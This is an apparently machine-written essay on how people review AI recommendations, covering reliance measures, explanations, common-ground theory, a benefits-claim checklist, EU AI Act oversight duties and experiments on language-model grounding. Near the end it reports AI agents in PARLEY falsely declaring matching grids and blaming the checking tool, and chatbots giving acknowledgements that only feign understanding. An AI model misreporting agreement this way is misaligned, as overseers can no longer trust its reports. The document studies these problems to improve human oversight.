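# Common ground and explanation when people and AI systems decide together

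## How a person and an AI system make a decision together

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system recommends an answer or carries out a task, and a person (the reviewer) checks the result. The reviewer can accept, change or reject it, and is usually responsible for the outcome. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives two typical examples: software that helps doctors plan care by predicting which patients will return to hospital, and software that helps a judge decide on bail by estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. The hope is that people and machines make different mistakes, so each can correct some of the other's. Reviewers can do this only if they can tell the system's right recommendations from its wrong ones, which is different from trusting or liking the system.

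*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reduces the process to two steps, though real decisions have a few more parts. First, the system makes a recommendation about a case and possibly explains it. Then a person decides, using the case itself, the recommendation and any explanation.

### One decision from start to finish

Breast cancer screening in Germany is a well-documented example. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 sites. For 260,739 of them, at least one radiologist used a viewer with AI support.

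Each woman has four X-ray images, which two radiologists read independently. The software tags examinations that look clearly harmless as normal and a small group as highly suspicious. The radiologist first reads the suspicious examinations without further help. An alert appears only if the radiologist marks one of them as unsuspicious. It points to the suspicious region, and the radiologist accepts or rejects it. When either radiologist finds a case suspicious, at least three doctors discuss it in a consensus conference. If they still find it suspicious, the clinic recalls the woman for further tests.

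Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts, accepting 1,077 and rejecting 1,156. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Doctors also took 8,032 examinations to a consensus conference although the software had tagged them normal, and 20 of those women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, with no rise in recalls. Radiologists chose when to use the viewer, so the comparison relies on statistical adjustment rather than random assignment.

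The woman lives with the medical result, but the radiologist may also face legal liability, which the software can increase. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 lay people acted as jurors. One of the researchers warned that missing an abnormality the AI had found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it with no AI at all. How the review is arranged also affects blame. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a later experiment in which mock jurors considered a case where a radiologist missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. They were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the flag.

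The person who reviews an AI system's work sometimes bears few of the consequences of the decision. In January 2026 Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people, began a pilot in six states that requires advance approval for 13 services. Vendors' AI software checks the paperwork, and a licensed clinician must make the final decision. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes a cattle farmer in Oklahoma who travelled ten hours over two trips to get one spinal injection. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that use of the targeted procedures fell by about 20% in six months, but researchers could not say whether the missing procedures were waste or legitimate care, so nobody can say whether the clinicians reviewed well.

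### Reviewing work that an agent has already done

The radiologist and the Medicare clinician judge one case at a time, before treatment goes ahead. Overseeing an AI agent is different because an agent carries out many steps on its own, using tools such as a web browser or a file system. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that an agent may delete files, move money or expose private data along the way. Someone who reads only the finished product can learn of this too late, or never.

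People who review agents therefore have to approve actions as well as inspect products. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, recommends treating the two as separate checks and reports that only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did. Errors can be hard to see in the product. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), where participants judged whether an agent had completed its task, one agent mistook a fictional place name in a CV for a real European location. Another read the existing reviews but did not filter out the old ones before updating a spreadsheet.

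All of this gets worse as the amount of work to review grows. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a programmer whose weekly code changes had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. Showing reviewers every step may not solve this, since participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) missed small but consequential errors in such a display. The checks that reviewers run may also not be useful. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examined programming tasks with silent defects, and in 23 instances participants ran only generic checks, such as rerunning an existing example or telling the agent to check its own work.

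Oversight of this kind is a series of small decisions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found that developers begin overseeing an agent when they configure it and plan the task, and continue through verification. In each decision, as in the radiologist's, the reviewer accepts or rejects something that is either right or wrong.

### The four outcomes

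Together, those two facts give four possible outcomes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) counted how often each occurred in an experiment where 240 people judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. Each participant saw 16 listings with recommendations from the language model GPT-5.1. Car experts had determined the correct answers beforehand, and the researchers chose the listings so that the model was right on 75% of them. The figures below are shares of all decisions in the AI-only support group, who saw the recommendations without explanations.

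| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right | 50.8% | 24.2% |
| Recommendation is wrong | 14.1% | 10.9% |

Participants ended with the right answer about 62% of the time, while the model alone would have scored 75%. The 62% is the model's accuracy plus the errors that participants corrected, minus the right answers that they changed to wrong ones (75 + 10.9 − 24.2). When there are more than two possible answers, a person can also reject a wrong answer and choose another wrong one, so formal measures count detecting an error separately from correcting it.

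An auditor of such a review has to focus on the system's wrong recommendations, because a reviewer can improve on the system only by catching those. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 990 of them right, and a reviewer approves them all. The resulting decisions are 99% accurate, but the reviewer has caught none of the ten errors.

Rejecting a correct answer can also do harm, and how much depends on the setting. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) considers community health workers who consult a chatbot. For them, accepting an incorrect answer is the more dangerous error, because they may give the wrong dose, whereas a worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on training, supervisors and peers. In radiology, rejecting a correct alert can be dangerous too, since the radiologist may send home a woman with cancer.

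### Reliance, too much of it and too little

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of the measures that researchers use, Raees and Papangelis (2026) stress that trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour. A person may distrust a system and have to use it anyway. Reliance means going with the system's answer when one's own would have been different. Agreement alone does not show reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) leaves out cases in which the person and the system gave the same answer from the start, because nobody can tell whether the system had any influence. Accepting one of the German alerts does show reliance, because the radiologist has already called the images unsuspicious and changes their mind by accepting. The car buyers saw the recommendation from the outset, so their acceptances include both reliance and ordinary agreement.

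Overreliance means following the system more than is best for the decision, and underreliance means following it less than is best. Many researchers apply these terms to single outcomes, so that accepting any wrong recommendation counts as overreliance and rejecting any right one counts as underreliance. Fok and Weld object with an example in which a loan officer follows the system's recommendation on two identical applications, and one borrower repays while the other defaults. Judged by outcomes, the officer relied on the system properly in one case and improperly in the other, though nothing distinguished the applications. Fok and Weld would instead judge the person's strategy, by whether the person followed the system when it was more likely than they were to be right.

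In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) also found an apparent contradiction in several experiments where people using an AI system did worse than the system alone. That result suggests people followed the system too little, but most of the loss came from accepting its errors, which counts as overreliance when reliance is measured by outcomes. Guo and colleagues resolve the contradiction by separating how often people follow the system from how well they choose when to follow it. Audits still need to count accepted errors because those errors affect the patient or the borrower, but the count is a poor basis for blaming the reviewer.

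When a person and an AI system decide together, the usual goal is complementary performance, which means a better result than either achieves alone. This is hard to achieve. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, which Bansal and colleagues cite, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the model alone 87.0%, and the two together 74.6%. People did much better with the model's help, but the pair was still less accurate than the model alone.

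### What a system can show the reviewer

An explanation, in the broad sense common in this research, is any information about why the system made a recommendation, given along with that recommendation. Suppose a system rates a used car as overpriced. Besides the verdict, the screen could show any of the following.

| Information | What the reviewer might see |
|---|---|
| Feature highlights | The mileage and the registration year stand out in colour as the entries that weighed most. |
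| Similar cases | Three earlier listings of the same model appear beside this one, with their prices and verdicts. |
| Counterfactual | "With 60,000 km less on the clock, the verdict would have been 'reasonable'." |
| Prose justification | A short paragraph argues that the price is too high for a car with worn seats and no service record. |
| Reasoning trace | The reviewer can open the text that the language model wrote before its answer, including comparisons it dropped. |
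| Confidence figure | "Overpriced, 80% confident." |

The boundaries between these categories are loose. A confidence figure gives no reason for an answer, but it takes up screen space that an explanation could use, and researchers often test the two against each other. Written explanations don't always argue for the system's verdict. *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking, compares text that justifies the verdict with text that explains why the system is uncertain. A justification can look like a reasoning trace, but it is written to support an answer, while a trace comes before the answer. Neither necessarily describes what actually produced the output.

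How useful a confidence figure is depends on its calibration and its discrimination. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right, so about 80% of the verdicts it marks 80% should be correct. It discriminates well if its confidence figures separate right answers from wrong ones. A system that is right about three cars in four and reports 75% confidence every time has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its figure doesn't help the reviewer choose which verdicts to doubt. A system that reported 52% on every right verdict and 51% on every wrong one would have very poor calibration, but anyone who knew the pattern could find all its errors.

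Reviewers also vary in how well they tell right recommendations from wrong ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, in which the overseer, like a radar operator, must notice signs that something is wrong among much that is normal. A simple indicator of success is the gap between how often a reviewer accepts right recommendations and how often they accept wrong ones. In the used-car group with AI-only support, participants accepted 67.8% of the right recommendations and 56.2% of the wrong ones, which suggests they could tell them apart slightly.

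### The puzzle about explanations

Explanations were supposed to widen that gap, because the reviewer would look again if the stated reason made no sense. Bansal and colleagues tested this with 1,626 participants, who judged the sentiment of beer and book reviews or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). They selected cases on which the system was about as accurate as a person, because earlier experiments had mostly used systems far better than their users, which left people little to correct.

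People and the system together outperformed either alone, but explanations brought no significant gain over showing only the system's confidence. Explanations often raised accuracy when the system was right and lowered it when the system was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. In the beer reviews, for example, a participant who sees an enthusiastic opening sentence highlighted as the reason for "positive" might stop reading before the damning last line.

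The used-car experiment had much the same result with a far more recent model. Comparing all participants who saw prose explanations with all who did not, Mishra and colleagues found that acceptance of right recommendations rose from 69.9% to 74.6%. Rejection of wrong ones went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Overall accuracy rose by about three percentage points, but there is no good evidence that participants judged better rather than just agreeing more often. The model was right three times in four, and with two possible answers, increasing agreement equally for right and wrong recommendations raises accuracy whenever the system is right more than half the time.

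One exception to this pattern is *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which also used LSAT questions, with a model that answered 60% of them correctly. Participants scored 48.5% when they saw only the model's predictions and 72.5% when they also saw explanations by a language model. The group that saw explanations recovered from more of the model's errors than any other group, but still from fewer than half. Fok and Weld argued in 2023 that explanations help only when they let the reader check the answer, and that written rationales for logic questions do not let the reader do this. Either the newer explanations are easier to check, or explanations can also help in other ways.

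## Deciding what the reviewer and the system must share

To judge the reason "overpriced, because of the mileage", a reviewer must know what the system counts as overpriced, which listing it used, and whether its input included the service record. A reviewer who is mistaken about any of this may approve a reason that seems sensible but applies to a different car. Anyone setting up a review therefore has to decide what the reviewer and the system must share before choosing what to put on the screen. Psychologists of language have a theory of this kind of sharing, though they developed it for conversation between people.

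### How two people come to understand each other

In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) seated two students at tables with a screen between them. Both had the same 12 cards, each showing an abstract figure made of tangram pieces, the seven shapes of a Chinese puzzle. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange hers the same way. They could talk as much as they liked. Eight pairs did this six times, with the same figures in a new order each time.

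Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth. Their speaking turns fell from 3.7 per figure to about one. One director began with "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" and ended with "the ice skater".

Descriptions also got shorter within each round, by 4.6 words per position in the first round but only 0.4 in the sixth. The last few cards in a round are easy to tell apart, but that alone doesn't explain the change between rounds, because the cards ran out at the same rate every time. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs conclude that the pairs were reusing descriptions they had already agreed on. They also cite an earlier finding that speakers shorten their descriptions in this way only if the listener can answer back.

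Reaching such an agreement takes two phases, presentation and acceptance. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) give the example of a man who says to a woman, "do you and your husband have a car?" She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she says no. On their account, he had not yet managed to ask his question when he finished the sentence, because she had not understood it. His sentence was the presentation, and her query, his reply and the start of her answer made up the acceptance.

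People keep checking until both believe that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes, which Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion. How much they check depends on the purpose. A nod is enough for gossip, but callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back more than 70% of the time. The two parties can also set different criteria. A father teaching his five-year-old a game may go on testing long after the boy thinks he has understood.

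People look for positive evidence that they have been understood, not just an absence of complaints. This evidence can be an "uh huh", steady attention, or a next remark that fits. A fitting remark is good evidence because its content shows how the listener understood what came before. But Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs point out that a listener who carries on may have misunderstood without realising it, or may be pretending to understand.

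All this checking takes effort, and according to the theory, people minimise their combined work. A speaker will offer a rough description and let the listener correct it if that is quicker than composing a perfect one. A system that gives a recommendation but takes no questions removes this option, so the reviewer has to make all the corrections alone.

The medium changes how much effort each kind of checking takes. Clark and Brennan list eight properties that a medium may have: the parties share a place, see each other, hear each other, receive messages as they are produced, can send at the same time, keep their turns in order, can reread messages, and can revise them before sending. Face-to-face talk has the first six, while email has only the last two. A recommendation in a queue is much like an email. The reviewer can reread it but cannot interrupt, and has to describe in writing what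 they could point to in person. Clark and Brennan also observe that people say more in each turn when changing speakers takes more effort, which may be one reason automated recommendations are long.

Some of these difficulties are easy to reduce. A screen that shows the bank statement next to the recommendation gives the reviewer something close to a shared view. Delay is harder, because the system may write a recommendation on Monday about a file that changes on Tuesday. The reviewer can discover this from the written record only if it includes when the system wrote the recommendation and which documents it used.

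Applying research on grounding to a reviewer and an AI system is an extension by analogy. *Seeing eye to eye* (2002), a review of grounding in work groups, notes that researchers have studied the process mainly in the laboratory, in face-to-face talk between two people. But it argues that grounding also matters for telephone calls, text and spoken dialogue systems.

### Knowing the same thing, and knowing that the other knows it

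Suppose Ken and Maggy agree to meet at the British Museum at noon. *Common Ground* (Clark, 2025) uses this example to show why each of them must both expect the meeting and believe that the other expects it. If Ken suspects that Maggy missed his message, he may go to her hotel instead, even though she got it and is on her way to the museum.

Miller, Pfau and colleagues (2017), in *Logics of Common Ground*, put the difference in symbols. For a group G and a statement φ, they write EB_G φ when everyone in G believes φ, which is shared belief. Common belief, CB_G φ, also requires everyone to believe that everyone believes it, and so on without end:

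CB_G φ = EB_G φ and EB_G EB_G φ and EB_G EB_G EB_G φ and …

Nobody could check an endless list. Clark counts 30 separate propositions for two people after four levels, and more than 11,000 for ten people. To avoid this, Clark follows the philosopher David Lewis in looking for a shared basis. This is something both parties have that indicates to each of them that both have it and that φ holds. Ken and Maggy's shared basis is their spoken agreement. In a review, a list of the documents used can serve as a similar basis if the software prints it on every recommendation and the reviewer has good reason to think it accurate.

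The terminology for common ground varies. The reference article *Common Ground in Pragmatics* reserves "mutual" for common ground and uses "shared" more broadly, while some computer scientists call any overlap in knowledge common ground, even if neither side is aware of the overlap.

The logic also separates believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as true for some purpose. Miller and colleagues define common ground, in its more general form, as a common belief that everyone accepts the statement:

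CA_G φ ↔ CB_G EA_G φ

Here EA_G φ means that everyone in G accepts φ. Acceptance can change with the context in a way that belief does not. In one of their examples, an unmanned search aircraft reports that a region is empty. Its operator orders a search there anyway, so the aircraft accepts that the region is not empty in order to plan the flight. Both the report and the acceptance are legitimate, but someone who read the flight plan as a report would wrongly conclude that the aircraft had found the region not to be empty. The same confusion can arise in an office when software treats a claimant's stated rent as correct to finish a calculation, so the reviewer needs to know that nobody has verified it.

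What people accept for one activity can conflict with the assumptions they bring to it. Miller and colleagues give priority to what is accepted for the activity, and they call the combined result salient common ground. For example, if an agency normally averages income over three months but a tribunal has ordered it to use twelve for this claimant, the order takes precedence. Problems arise when the officer knows about the order but it hasn't been entered into the software.

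The logic is limited as a guide to practice because it assumes that reasoners believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Miller and colleagues accept this as a simplification that holds for neither people nor robots. The logic also describes common ground once it exists, but doesn't explain how anyone establishes it.

It is also easy to mistake the effect of extra information for an effect of common ground. *Unconfounding Common Ground* argues that an experiment on common ground must hold the information constant and vary only whether it is common. If one group of reviewers gets an extra letter in the file and catches more errors, the letter may simply have been useful. A proper test would give the letter to every reviewer and to the system, and tell only half of the reviewers that the system had it too.

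### How common ground fails without anyone noticing

Reviewing is work as well as communication. In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) extended the theory from conversation to relay races, road traffic and football coaching. They argue that activity is joint only if the parties intend to work together and what each does depends on what the other does. By that definition, two researchers who each write half a paper and staple the halves together are working in parallel rather than jointly, and arguably so is an official who signs whatever the software produces.

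The parties also need an agreement, usually unspoken, that each will give up some convenience for the joint task, help repair misunderstandings, and warn the others before dropping out. Klein and colleagues call this the Basic Compact and illustrate it with Bob, who wants to follow Alice's car home from a party because he does not know the way. Alice has to drive more slowly than usual and avoid complicated shortcuts. If a third person arranged the convoy, Bob cannot be sure Alice has agreed, and when she turns down several side streets he may decide she is lost and stop following her.

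Besides common ground, the arrangement depends on interpredictability and directability. Interpredictability means each party can foresee reasonably well what the other will do, including how long it will take. Directability means one party can deliberately change what the other is doing when conditions change. A reviewer who can see that an AI agent is about to email the wrong client but cannot hold the message has interpredictability without directability.

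Klein and colleagues repeatedly found one kind of failure, in which one person wrongly assumes that another knows something. The other person does not realize they are supposed to know it, so they never ask, and the first person takes the silence as confirmation. In one case, a speaker asked an assistant to send a colleague the "presentation" he would need in Vienna. She sent the slides, but the speaker had also meant the handouts for an exercise, and the colleague nearly left without them.

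Automation can fail in the same way. In a flight simulator, pilots entered altitude limits for an approach to one runway and then had to switch to another. The automation signalled that it had accepted the new runway, but it also deleted the limits. A human co-pilot would have kept them, since they still applied. The only sign of the deletion was that two indications disappeared from the display. Of 18 experienced pilots, 4 never noticed or understood what had happened, 12 noticed but could not recover before the aircraft broke the limits, and 2 recovered in time.

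Klein and colleagues doubt that having the receiver report back what they have understood does much to prevent misunderstandings between people, because someone who sees no ambiguity sees nothing to report. They think the speaker in the Vienna case would have done better to explain that he wanted the colleague to run the same programme he had run himself. Part of their doubt does not apply to software, which can report back every time, whether or not anything seems ambiguous. But the reviewer has to read all those reports, and routine ones are easy to skip.

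Klein and colleagues also borrow a four-step ladder from Herbert Clark's *Using Language* (1996), in which a person attends to a message, perceives its contents, understands it and acts on it. It is usually safe to infer earlier steps from a later one, since somebody who acts on a message has probably read it, but the reverse is risky because somebody who received a message may not have understood it. An "approve" button makes even the first kind of inference less safe, because a reviewer can press it without reading anything.

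### Explaining what the other side does not know

Differences in what the parties know can also guide the choice of explanation. In *Finding Uncommon Ground*, Spillner, Zargham and colleagues (2025) imagine a household robot that puts a birthday cake out on the patio, and its owner asks why. The robot could answer that the cake has to stay cool, but that wouldn't help, because the owner already knows it. The owner expected to find the cake in the fridge and doesn't know that it does not fit there, or perhaps that the patio is cold today.

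Spillner and colleagues call this difference "uncommon ground" and propose that the explanation state whatever the person is least likely to know. The robot would estimate this from a record of its earlier dealings with the same person. The explanation may fill a gap in the owner's knowledge or reveal a disagreement. An owner who thinks a patio is no place for a cake can then correct the robot. This is close to what a reviewer needs, because the missing item shows where to look for the error, whether the reviewer or the system made it.

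Their worked model represents knowledge as explicit facts and rules, so it is easy to isolate the one that differs. More important for reviewing, the owner asks for an explanation because the result is surprising. A reviewer who expects the same wrong answer as the system will not be surprised, so they will not ask. Surprise is a good reason to give an explanation, but a review also needs some checks when nothing looks odd.

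### A checklist, worked through for a benefits claim

The theory suggests six things to settle. Suppose a city pays housing support to people with a monthly income of up to €1,400 and uses software to draft the decisions. The software recommends refusing a woman's claim for March because her income was €1,650. An officer has to approve or reject the draft.

| What to settle | In this claim |
|---|---|
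| The goal and the standard of success | The right decision is the one that the rules give for her circumstances in March. Speed and the number of refusals do not count. |
| The object under discussion | The claim is the amended form of 12 April, and it replaces the form she sent on 2 April. |
| The information each side lacks | The software has no access to post or telephone notes. The officer has not read all 14 months of bank statements. |
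| The system's known weak spots | The software counts every incoming transfer as income unless the bank has labelled it as something else. |
| The present state of the work | The software wrote the draft on Monday. Nobody has sent a letter, and a document arrived on Tuesday. |
| Who may stop it | The officer can hold this decision. The head of the unit can take the software out of use. |

Tuesday's document is a letter from the woman's sister confirming that she lent the woman €400 in March. The rules do not count loans as income, so the correct figure is €1,250 and the woman qualifies. The software explained that her income exceeded the limit by €250. That accurately describes how it reached the refusal, and an officer without the other facts would probably find it decisive. The entries about weak spots and missing information let an officer see that the refusal is wrong.

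They can also stop the officer from rejecting a correct recommendation. Suppose the bank statements show that the sister has sent €400 every month for over a year, and show no repayments. The "loan" then looks like regular support, which the rules may well count. The software has information the officer lacks, and an officer who relied on the letter alone would overrule the software too quickly.

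Going through all six points for every claim would waste effort. The standard of success, the weak spots and the power to stop the system stay much the same, so the city can settle them when it introduces the software and again whenever the software changes. The other three need attention for each claim. This division follows a distinction that Klein and colleagues adopt from Clark between what the parties bring to a task, what has happened since it began, and how things stand now.

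For each point, the city also has to decide what counts as evidence that both sides share it. A ticked box is weak evidence, for the same reason that "uh huh" is. It would be better for the software to print the date of the form and the transfers it counted, and for the officer to write down which sum is in dispute. The list comes from a theory of conversation, so only a trial could show whether it raises the error detection rate.

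### What the law requires, and what a decision-maker could write down

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, deals with some of the same issues. It applies to high-risk systems, which include software that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

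Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties would apply to benefits software from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so a city has to check which date is in force.

Article 14 closely matches the checklist on weak spots and on the power to stop the system. The article itself does not require anyone to settle what a right decision is in a given case, or to list what the reviewer knows and the system does not. It does require that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The checklist has no equivalent because common ground theory concerns what people know and covers little of how readily they defer.

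The Article also concerns what the design makes possible, but an officer may have every means of understanding the software and still not understand it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues propose that anyone who decides whether to deploy an advanced AI system should write a Personal Understanding Statement. Its main claim is that the writer understands enough to make this particular decision.

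The statement covers four subjects: the argument that the system is safe, the system in its setting, the decision and its consequences, and the reasons for framing the decision this way. For each, the writer gives evidence that they can reason about it, explain it, predict what would follow if something changed, challenge it and revise it. Nobody can master every part of a large safety argument, so the writer marks each part as either direct grasp, meaning they can reconstruct and defend it themselves, or warranted deference, meaning they rely on somebody else's understanding and explain why that is justified.

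The most useful component for a reviewer is a register of what the writer does not understand. Each entry records separately how well the writer understands the item and whether the decision depends on it. The benefits officer might not know how the software reads scanned bank statements, but that gap does no harm if the officer can read the statements directly. Not knowing whether the software counts loans as income does matter, because the refusal depends on it. Barrett and colleagues would have the writer close such a gap, defer to someone with a stated reason, or not decide.

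They applied the method to a fictional robotics company and to a published argument that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They found that writing such a statement was plausible and that they could devise tests of the writer's understanding, such as confronting the writer with a convincing but flawed piece of automated output. They have not yet tried the tests on anyone, so there is no evidence that people who write good statements also make good decisions. Writing a full statement for every housing claim would be far too much work. A full statement would suit the city's decision to adopt the software, while the officers could keep a short register of the gaps that affect their cases.

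### Whether a language model can share anything

Officers may soon discuss a draft with a language model instead of reading a fixed report. The model can produce responses that look like acts of grounding, such as "understood", a restatement of the point about the loan and a sensible question. But common ground consists of beliefs, including beliefs about what the other party believes, and a sceptic will say that a model can produce these responses without having any beliefs.

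The theory's founders give the sceptic some support. Clark describes artificial agents as "nonstandard agents", which lack a life history and membership of cultural communities, and suggests that people deal with them by a kind of pretence. A nuclear physicist talking to a chatbot cannot assume the common ground that two physicists would share. Klein and colleagues wrote in 2004 that no automation, existing or foreseeable, could enter fully into the compact that people make with each other. Part of their reason was that the human partner has to make up for whatever the machine cannot do, and this still deserves attention, although they were writing long before today's language models.

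The idea of acceptance helps only a little. Arguably, the model need not believe that the €400 is a loan, provided it treats the sum as one in everything it writes. But Miller and colleagues' definition still requires the parties to believe that everyone accepts the statement, so the sceptic can raise the same objection about that belief.

A better reply is that the officer needs to know what the model will do with the information, and can find out by looking at what it does. The model does not need to believe anything. After it has "noted" the loan, the income figure should fall from €1,650 to €1,250, and the draft should change from refusal to approval. If the figure stays the same, the acknowledgement was useless. The pilots in the simulator also had an acknowledgement, but the altitude limits were gone. This is not a lower standard invented for machines, since people also judge whether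 a listener has understood by what the listener does next.

The test works only when a misunderstanding would change the result, so the officer needs a claim that falls above or below the limit depending on how the model treats the loan. If the woman's income had been €900 including the loan, the model would have recommended approval whether or not it had understood the point about loans, and the officer would have learned nothing. Even if the model passes once, it may handle the same transfer differently in April. The next section covers experiments on how well current models do in such exchanges.

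## Checking that both sides mean the same thing

When an officer tells a language model that a transfer was a loan, the officer can check the income figure to see whether the model took this into account. Researchers test grounding in a similar way, by giving a person and a model a puzzle in which a misunderstanding puts the wrong piece on the board. The researchers know which piece the speaker meant, so they can also count the misunderstandings that neither partner noticed.

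### A puzzle with two partial views

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) uses a puzzle taken from earlier research on pairs of people. One partner, the Helper, sees a target pattern of four pieces. The other, the Worker, has 24 pieces, many of them similar, but cannot see the target. The Helper describes each piece in a text chat, and the Worker has to find it and put it in the right place. "The pink spiral" may seem clear to a Helper who sees only one, while the Worker has two that turn in opposite directions.

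All 40 participants worked with the model GPT-4.1, half as Helper and half as Worker. Each pair solved a practice puzzle and then four more. The same pieces came back in new arrangements, so partners could reuse a name once they had agreed on it, as Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's students did with "the ice skater". In half of the pairs, the Helper had a shared view, a picture of the Worker's board sent with each of the Worker's messages, while the other Helpers had only the Worker's words.

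Some of Poelitz and colleagues' results matched published findings on human pairs. Pairs got more puzzles exactly right with a shared view. Human Helpers who could see the board needed fewer words as the puzzles went on, and Workers asked them fewer questions. People also picked up the model's vocabulary. After GPT-4.1 mentioned the pieces' identification numbers, some Helpers began to write things like "put ID0 on 0,0". The model adapted less and kept writing "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" when "the checkerboard" would have been enough.

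The differences matter more for anyone reviewing a system's work. Pairs with GPT-4.1 did not become more accurate with practice. In earlier research, human pairs compensated for the lack of a shared view by asking and confirming more. Pairs with GPT-4.1 used no more words without a shared view, and they asked and corrected less. When one participant asked "is that right?", GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the board and gave the next instruction. Corrections also didn't last. One Helper had the model turn a cream piece 90 degrees, then had to ask for the same turn again in the next puzzle.

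When people ask each other fewer questions over time, it usually means they understand each other better. But Poelitz and colleagues suspect that their participants stopped asking questions because GPT-4.1 did not build on them. A reviewer may stop questioning a system for either reason, so a lack of questions is weak evidence that both sides mean the same thing.

### Newer models in similar games

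Later models have had similar trouble with human partners. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), partners took turns describing and choosing tangram figures like those in the 1986 experiment. Over five rounds, human pairs improved from 81% correct to 93%, while pairs of a person and GPT-5 improved from 54% to about 70%.

Two copies of GPT-5 working together raised their accuracy from 56% to 99%, so the model can settle on shared descriptions. But it mostly described the figures as arrangements of shapes, while people said what the figures looked like. When Jones and colleagues instructed the model to use short comparisons, as people do, its messages became as short as human ones and accuracy rose a little, but human-AI pairs still did much worse than human pairs. Style was therefore only part of the problem, and the rest may lie in how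 people and models see the figures.

Those partners could not discuss a description before choosing. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) let partners talk freely during a basket-matching game, with GPT-5.2 as the model. Only human pairs improved significantly over the four rounds. When the model gave the descriptions and a person chose, accuracy started at 85% and fell steeply. The model sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, and it kept introducing new words for baskets that the person had already identified. Some participants tried to ask for clarification and then gave up.

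Zeng and colleagues turned off GPT-5.2's reasoning so that it would reply quickly, which may have made it worse at keeping track. Pairs of models with reasoning on still showed no steady improvement, but the researchers ran each of those versions only once or twice.

Their transcripts also show that a detailed confirmation can make a partner seem to understand when it doesn't. When the model was choosing a basket, it often repeated the whole description, down to the "two small loop handles near the rim", while a human partner usually typed "got it". The model sometimes picked the wrong basket even after such a reply. Every detail in the reply had come from the description, so it showed only that the model could copy them.

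Two AI systems can also claim to agree when they don't. In *PARLEY* (2026), a set of cooperative puzzles for AI agents, a checking tool reported one remaining difference between a pair's grids, but the agents declared that the grids matched perfectly and blamed the tool for the discrepancy.

### How often models ask

Asking is the most direct way to find out which object somebody means, but language models have long done little of it. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took real conversations from teaching, emotional support and persuasion, and had GPT-3.5 write the expert's next message. The model's messages were 77.5% less likely than the human experts' to contain a clarifying question, a follow-up question or an acknowledgement. The researchers attributed this partly to preference training, which teaches a model to produce answers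 that people rate highly.

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examines logs of people using chatbots. The chatbots asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, and users did so in 6% of theirs. Human assistants in a comparison dataset also clarified in only 2% of turns, so the chatbots' low rate alone doesn't show a problem. But users had to correct the chatbots in 18% of their turns, compared with 3% for the human assistants. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the chatbots were failing to ask when a question was needed.

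Early misunderstandings also tended to continue. In one set of logs, 12% of conversations opened with a user signalling a problem, and after such a message, the user's next message also signalled a problem 30% of the time. The chatbots also produced many acknowledgements, which Shaikh and colleagues say give users a false sense of being understood.

They then built a test from opening messages that had tended to lead to trouble, mixed with others that needed no clarifying question. The models of the time responded correctly to 96% of the messages that needed no question and about 2% of the rest. Their average score was 23%, below the 33% expected from chance. A small model scored 54% when a second model predicted which messages would cause trouble and prompted it to ask.

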